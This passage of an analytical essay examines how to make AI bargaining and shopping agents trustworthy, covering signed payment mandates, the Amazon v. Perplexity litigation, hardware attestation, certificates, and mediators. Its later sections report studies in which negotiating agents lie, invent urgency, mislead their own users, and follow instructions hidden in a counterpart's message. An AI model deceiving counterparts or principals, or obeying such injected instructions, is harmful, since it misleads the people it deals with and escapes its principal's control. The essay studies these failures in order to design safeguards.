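Payment networks have gone furthest in using such proofs. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses signed requests to show a shop that it is dealing with an approved agent and not an unknown bot. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced a month earlier, records what a user has authorized in signed "mandates". A user might sign a mandate for a bicycle under $200. When the agent finds one, the shop signs the contents of the basket, and the user, if present, approves that exact basket. The card issuer also learns that an agent was involved. If the user later disputes the charge, these records show whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

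These schemes protect against theft and mistaken purchases, but an agent with valid credentials can still invent a quote. Verified identity helps a supplier that catches a bluff, because the chain can't come back under another name. Repeated dealing restrains a principal only if others can recognize it when they deal with it again.

Proof of authority can also hurt the principal. A seller who can read that the agent may spend $200 has little reason to accept $150. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured this loss in simulated negotiations where a counterpart that learns the principal's limit offers exactly that amount. A simple rule-based agent that kept the limit secret captured 70 per cent of the available gain on average. Adding one sentence that revealed the limit reduced this to zero. Real counterparts often fail to exploit what they know, so the usual loss is probably smaller.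 A safer proof would confirm that an offer is within the agent's authority without revealing the limit.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes for the appeals court that the core of the dispute is Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string identifying the assistant. Such a string would have let Amazon block the assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first managed to block the assistant.

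The suit relied on a federal law against computer hacking and its Californian equivalent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's response that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising. A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and barred the assistant from the store, but the appeals court suspended that order and then overturned it on 4 August.

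The appeals court held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents may use online platforms on a user's behalf.

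Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint to rely on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

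At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim in the amended suit, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. No ruling in the case so far requires a shopping agent to identify itself.

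In September 2026 Amazon blocked a second agent, Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. So even one of the largest technology companies had apparently released a shopping agent that didn't identify itself to the shop, although signed requests were available.

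Perplexity's reluctance to identify its agent to Amazon makes sense even if it trusts its rivals to identify theirs. Amazon blocks agents that identify themselves, regardless of what other agents do. Perplexity would therefore benefit from a promise by Amazon to admit identified agents, but not from a guarantee about other agents. Payment networks have an advantage in getting agents to identify themselves, because an agent that proves its identity to them can complete a purchase.

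Amazon's conduct suggests it wants more than openness. Its spokesperson said shopping agents should respect a business's decision whether to take part. Yet CNBC reported in January 2026 that online retailers were complaining about Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, which offered their products without asking. Amazon said the retailers could opt out. Perplexity and Meta, by contrast, were dealing with a shop that had already refused to take part.

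### Which model and instructions an agent runs

Hardware attestation relies on a secret key built into a processor at the factory. Suppose a chain runs its purchasing agent in a sealed part of such a processor. When the agent starts, the processor computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the software changes. The supplier sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash, which shows that the signature is new. The supplier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against a public list of inspected agents. If the hash covers the model, the surrounding code and the instructions, the supplier knows that the agent's instructions forbid invented quotes.

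The method already works for some cloud services. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and the phone sends data only to servers that can prove they run software Apple has published. No marketplace appears to require the same of bargaining agents.

A chain that owns the hardware could try to extract the key. In October 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from an Intel server with equipment that cost under $1,000, using an attack called TEE.fail. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a supplier could insist that the agent run in a data centre that the chain doesn't control.

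But a chain can cheat much more easily by falsely telling its certified agent that another supplier has quoted $1.80. The agent will repeat the claim in good faith, and every check will succeed because the software is what the chain said it was. An employee could also phone the supplier and bluff directly.

Suppliers could close this gap by signing their own quotes. If the agent may mention only quotes that a supplier has signed and must honor for a week, an invented quote becomes useless. The seller can check the signed quote instead of predicting whether the agent will invent one. Suppliers won't want competitors to see their prices, so an attested program could confirm that a lower signed quote exists without revealing who made it.

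### Restraint only towards agents that prove theirs

An agent that can read its counterpart's program can make its own cooperation depend on what that program is. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play for them, and the programs can read each other. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching, because the program defects against any other.

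For two principals with m = 1 whose agents bargain directly with each other, this gives each principal 10. A principal who switches to a program that always bluffs earns 6. Without the programs, bluffing against a restrained agent would have earned 12.

But the rule is fragile, because two programs written to cooperate will defect on each other if they differ by one space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust rule in 2019. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, regardless of what the other program does. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually ends in unconditional cooperation. A program that always bluffs would earn only 6.3 on average against it.

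#### The value of a certificate to a free rider

Certificates could achieve much the same without requiring agents to read each other's code. Suppose a certificate proves that an agent is restrained towards other certified agents and aggressive towards everyone else. For two principals with m = 1, the payoffs are:

| | B certified | B uncertified and aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A certified** | 10, 10 | 6, 6 |
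| **A uncertified and aggressive** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

If A were unconditionally honest, an aggressive B would earn 12. But A's agent bluffs whenever B's has no certificate, so B earns 6 without a certificate and 10 with one, and even a free rider does better by getting certified. The bluffing also means that A risks nothing by certifying first. If the certificate costs 0.5, A needs only a one in eight chance that B will get one too, whereas a chain with m = 4 that relies on trust alone needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will show restraint.

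The result depends on certificates being genuine. A principal with a false certificate earns 12 from a certified counterpart, who gets 1. If more than four ninths of certificates are false, an honest principal does better without one. Cheating earns 2 more than honest certification, so a free rider will cheat unless it expects to lose more than that from being caught.

#### Proof that reveals too much

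Inspection can expose information that has nothing to do with honesty. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries close to war. One has a strong army and could avoid the war by proving it, but inspectors would also discover where its defences are weak, so it refuses the inspection and the war breaks out. A chain faces a milder version of this problem if its agent's instructions contain both a ban on invented quotes and the highest price the chain will pay.

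DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that reveals private information only to counterparts whose own devices will reveal theirs and then act as agreed. Anyone who deviates learns nothing and is punished by the others. Such devices can provably support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player, including efficient outcomes. Ordinary disclosure can't always do this, because a player who has revealed a weakness can't take the information back. The theorem describes an ideal, and in 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton thought that no existing system had such abilities.

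### Rivals who never meet

Conditional restraint works when a principal's rival is also the party it bargains with, as when two people's agents haggle over a bicycle. The supermarket chains compete for the same shoppers but never bargain with each other, so chain A's agent has no dealings in which to reward or punish chain B.

Chain A could look B up in a public register and refrain from bluffing only if B is certified. In theory B again earns 6 without a certificate, but A would be punishing B by bluffing suppliers who had done nothing wrong. B could also register one honest agent and buy through another, since it never has to show A a certificate. The threat is weaker still with 30 chains. If 29 are certified and one isn't, the 29 must either all go back to bluffing or tolerate the exception. If they tolerate it, the uncertified chain earns 12, compared with the 10 it would earn by joining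 the scheme.

Suppliers are better placed than shoppers to reward certification, because they deal with the agents directly. A supplier can ignore any competing quote that an uncertified agent cites and still do business with it. If enough suppliers do this, a chain gains less from bluffing. Once the gain g falls below 1, a chain with m = 1 no longer prefers to bluff against an honest rival. Shoppers don't discourage bluffing in this way, because they never see how a chain's agent bargained and may find lower prices at the chain that bluffed.

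#### Mediators

A third party can also change the game in which principals choose their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, call this party a mediator. In one of their examples, two firms negotiate a contract through agents. Each firm picks an expensive or a cheap model, and firm 2 may add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its position. Without a mediator, both choose cheap models and firm 2 adds the tool, for payoffs of 3.90 each. With expensive models and no tool, they would earn 3.91 and 4.23.

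The mediator, such as a trading platform, could ban the tool. The firms would still choose cheap models but would earn 4.62 and 3.85, raising their total from 7.80 to 8.47. Firm 2 would be slightly worse off, so it would oppose the ban unless firm 1 shared its gain.

The mediator can also promise payments that it never has to make. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider two firms that need a common format for their agents' messages but prefer different ones. The firms earn 5 and 3 if both use the first format, 3 and 5 if both use the second, and −2 each if they use different formats. The mediator promises 8 to any firm that uses the first format when the other firm doesn't. Both firms then choose the first format, and the mediator pays nothing. Alternatively, it can toss a coin to decide which format to recommend to both firms, which gives each firm 4 on average.

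In the supermarket example, the promise becomes insurance for honest chains. With m = 4, a chain that is honest alone earns 1, while each chain earns 3 if both bluff. If an insurer promises 3 to any chain that is honest alone, that chain earns 4, and honesty becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Both chains then stay honest, and the insurer pays no claims. With m = 1, the insurer would have to pay each chain more than 2 even when both are honest, because each would otherwise prefer to exploit the other. Insurance is therefore cheap only when a lack of assurance is what keeps chains from being honest. The insurer also needs the same evidence as everyone else to tell which chain bluffed.

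### Tests of how agents behave

A signature or hash can't show whether a language model will follow an instruction to be honest. The model's developers can't derive that from its code either, so a certifier has to observe how the model bargains.

The results so far would justify certifying few agents as honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 320 simulated bargains each, over cheap goods such as rice and soap. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also scored the agents' honesty on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant full helpfulness. When one side knew both parties' price limits and the other knew only its own, the better-informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26.

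The most and least honest models earned almost the same, but each model bargained against a copy of itself. Whatever one copy gained the other lost, so the average was bound to be about half of the available surplus. The comparison therefore can't show whether an honest model would earn less against a dishonest one. The deception didn't work well, though, since the better-informed side usually got less than half.

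When the experimenters trained a small model to earn more as a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In one version, its average price was more than the buyer could afford, so the buyer lost money. A firm that buys a certified model and then trains it on the firm's own sales has, in effect, a different agent. Attestation would detect the change because the model's hash would no longer match the certified one.

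#### Whether the user is watching

A certifier also has to reproduce the conditions in which people use the agent. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. The agent either worked alone from written preferences or could consult its user, played by another language model, during the negotiation. Misconduct towards the counterpart included false statements about the state of the bargaining, made-up urgency and offers outside the agreed terms.

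| User's role | Misconduct towards the counterpart | Misconduct towards the user | Change in user's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2.6% | – | – |
| Present, but always leaves it to the agent | 3.7% | 8.6% | −0.3% |
| Takes part only at the start | 4.1% | 8.8% | +7.0% |
| Takes part throughout | 5.5% | 14.3% | +13.7% |

Misconduct had essentially no correlation with payoffs, so the users gained nothing from it. Most of the increase in misconduct came from inaccurate statements about the negotiation, which may be mistakes. The behaviour closest to inventing a quote was threatening to turn to buyers who didn't exist. This was counted as made-up urgency, which rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of runs.

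A certifier that tested agents without users would also have ranked some models wrongly. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards counterparts less often than Claude Sonnet 5 without a user (3.4 against 4.9 per cent of runs), but more often with one (12.9 against 8.1 per cent). GPT-5.6 Terra had a low rate with or without a user. The users were simulated, so real ones might change the ranking again.

#### Agents that the other side can redirect

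A well-behaved agent may also misbehave when the other side tampers with it. Liu tested 17 openly available models in 1,435 negotiation scenarios, some of which hid an instruction in the counterpart's message. Agents followed the hidden instruction in 5 to 57 per cent of those cases, depending on the model. Checking an agent's identity, authority or attested software would not have revealed the change.

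An agent can reach a deal and still behave badly, so its conduct has to be tested separately. Across the 17 models, in 48 per cent of the agreements the agent breached at least one duty to its principal, such as keeping the price limit secret or asking before exceeding its authority. Liu's published figures don't include false claims to the counterpart, which a certificate of restraint would mostly cover.

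### Who applies for a certificate

A lax certificate can attract only dishonest applicants. While everyone still trusts certificates, a principal with m = 1 earns 6 without one, 10 as an honest holder and 12 as a dishonest holder. The certificate is therefore worth 4 to an honest applicant and 6 to a dishonest one. If the certifier checks nothing and charges 5, only dishonest principals apply. To attract only honest ones, it has to reject more than a third of dishonest applicants. If it rejects half of them, the certificate is worth 3 on average to a dishonest applicant, and a fee of 3.5 would attract only honest principals.

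*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) used an independent dataset on website safety to compare sites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The difference remained when the comparison was limited to complex commercial sites. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its holders were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its annual checks in more than 1,000 cases.

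TRUSTe's income came from the sites it certified, and a certifier paid by the vendors of AI agents would have the same reason to be lenient. Changing who pays can help. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

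A certifier of purchasing agents could also run unannounced tests in the real market. It could pose as the only supplier of a new product and wait for the chain's agent to bargain. Any competing quote the agent mentions must then be false, so the certifier doesn't have to investigate what other suppliers offered. The chain's staff would instruct the agent as usual, and neither they nor the agent would know which supplier was the test.
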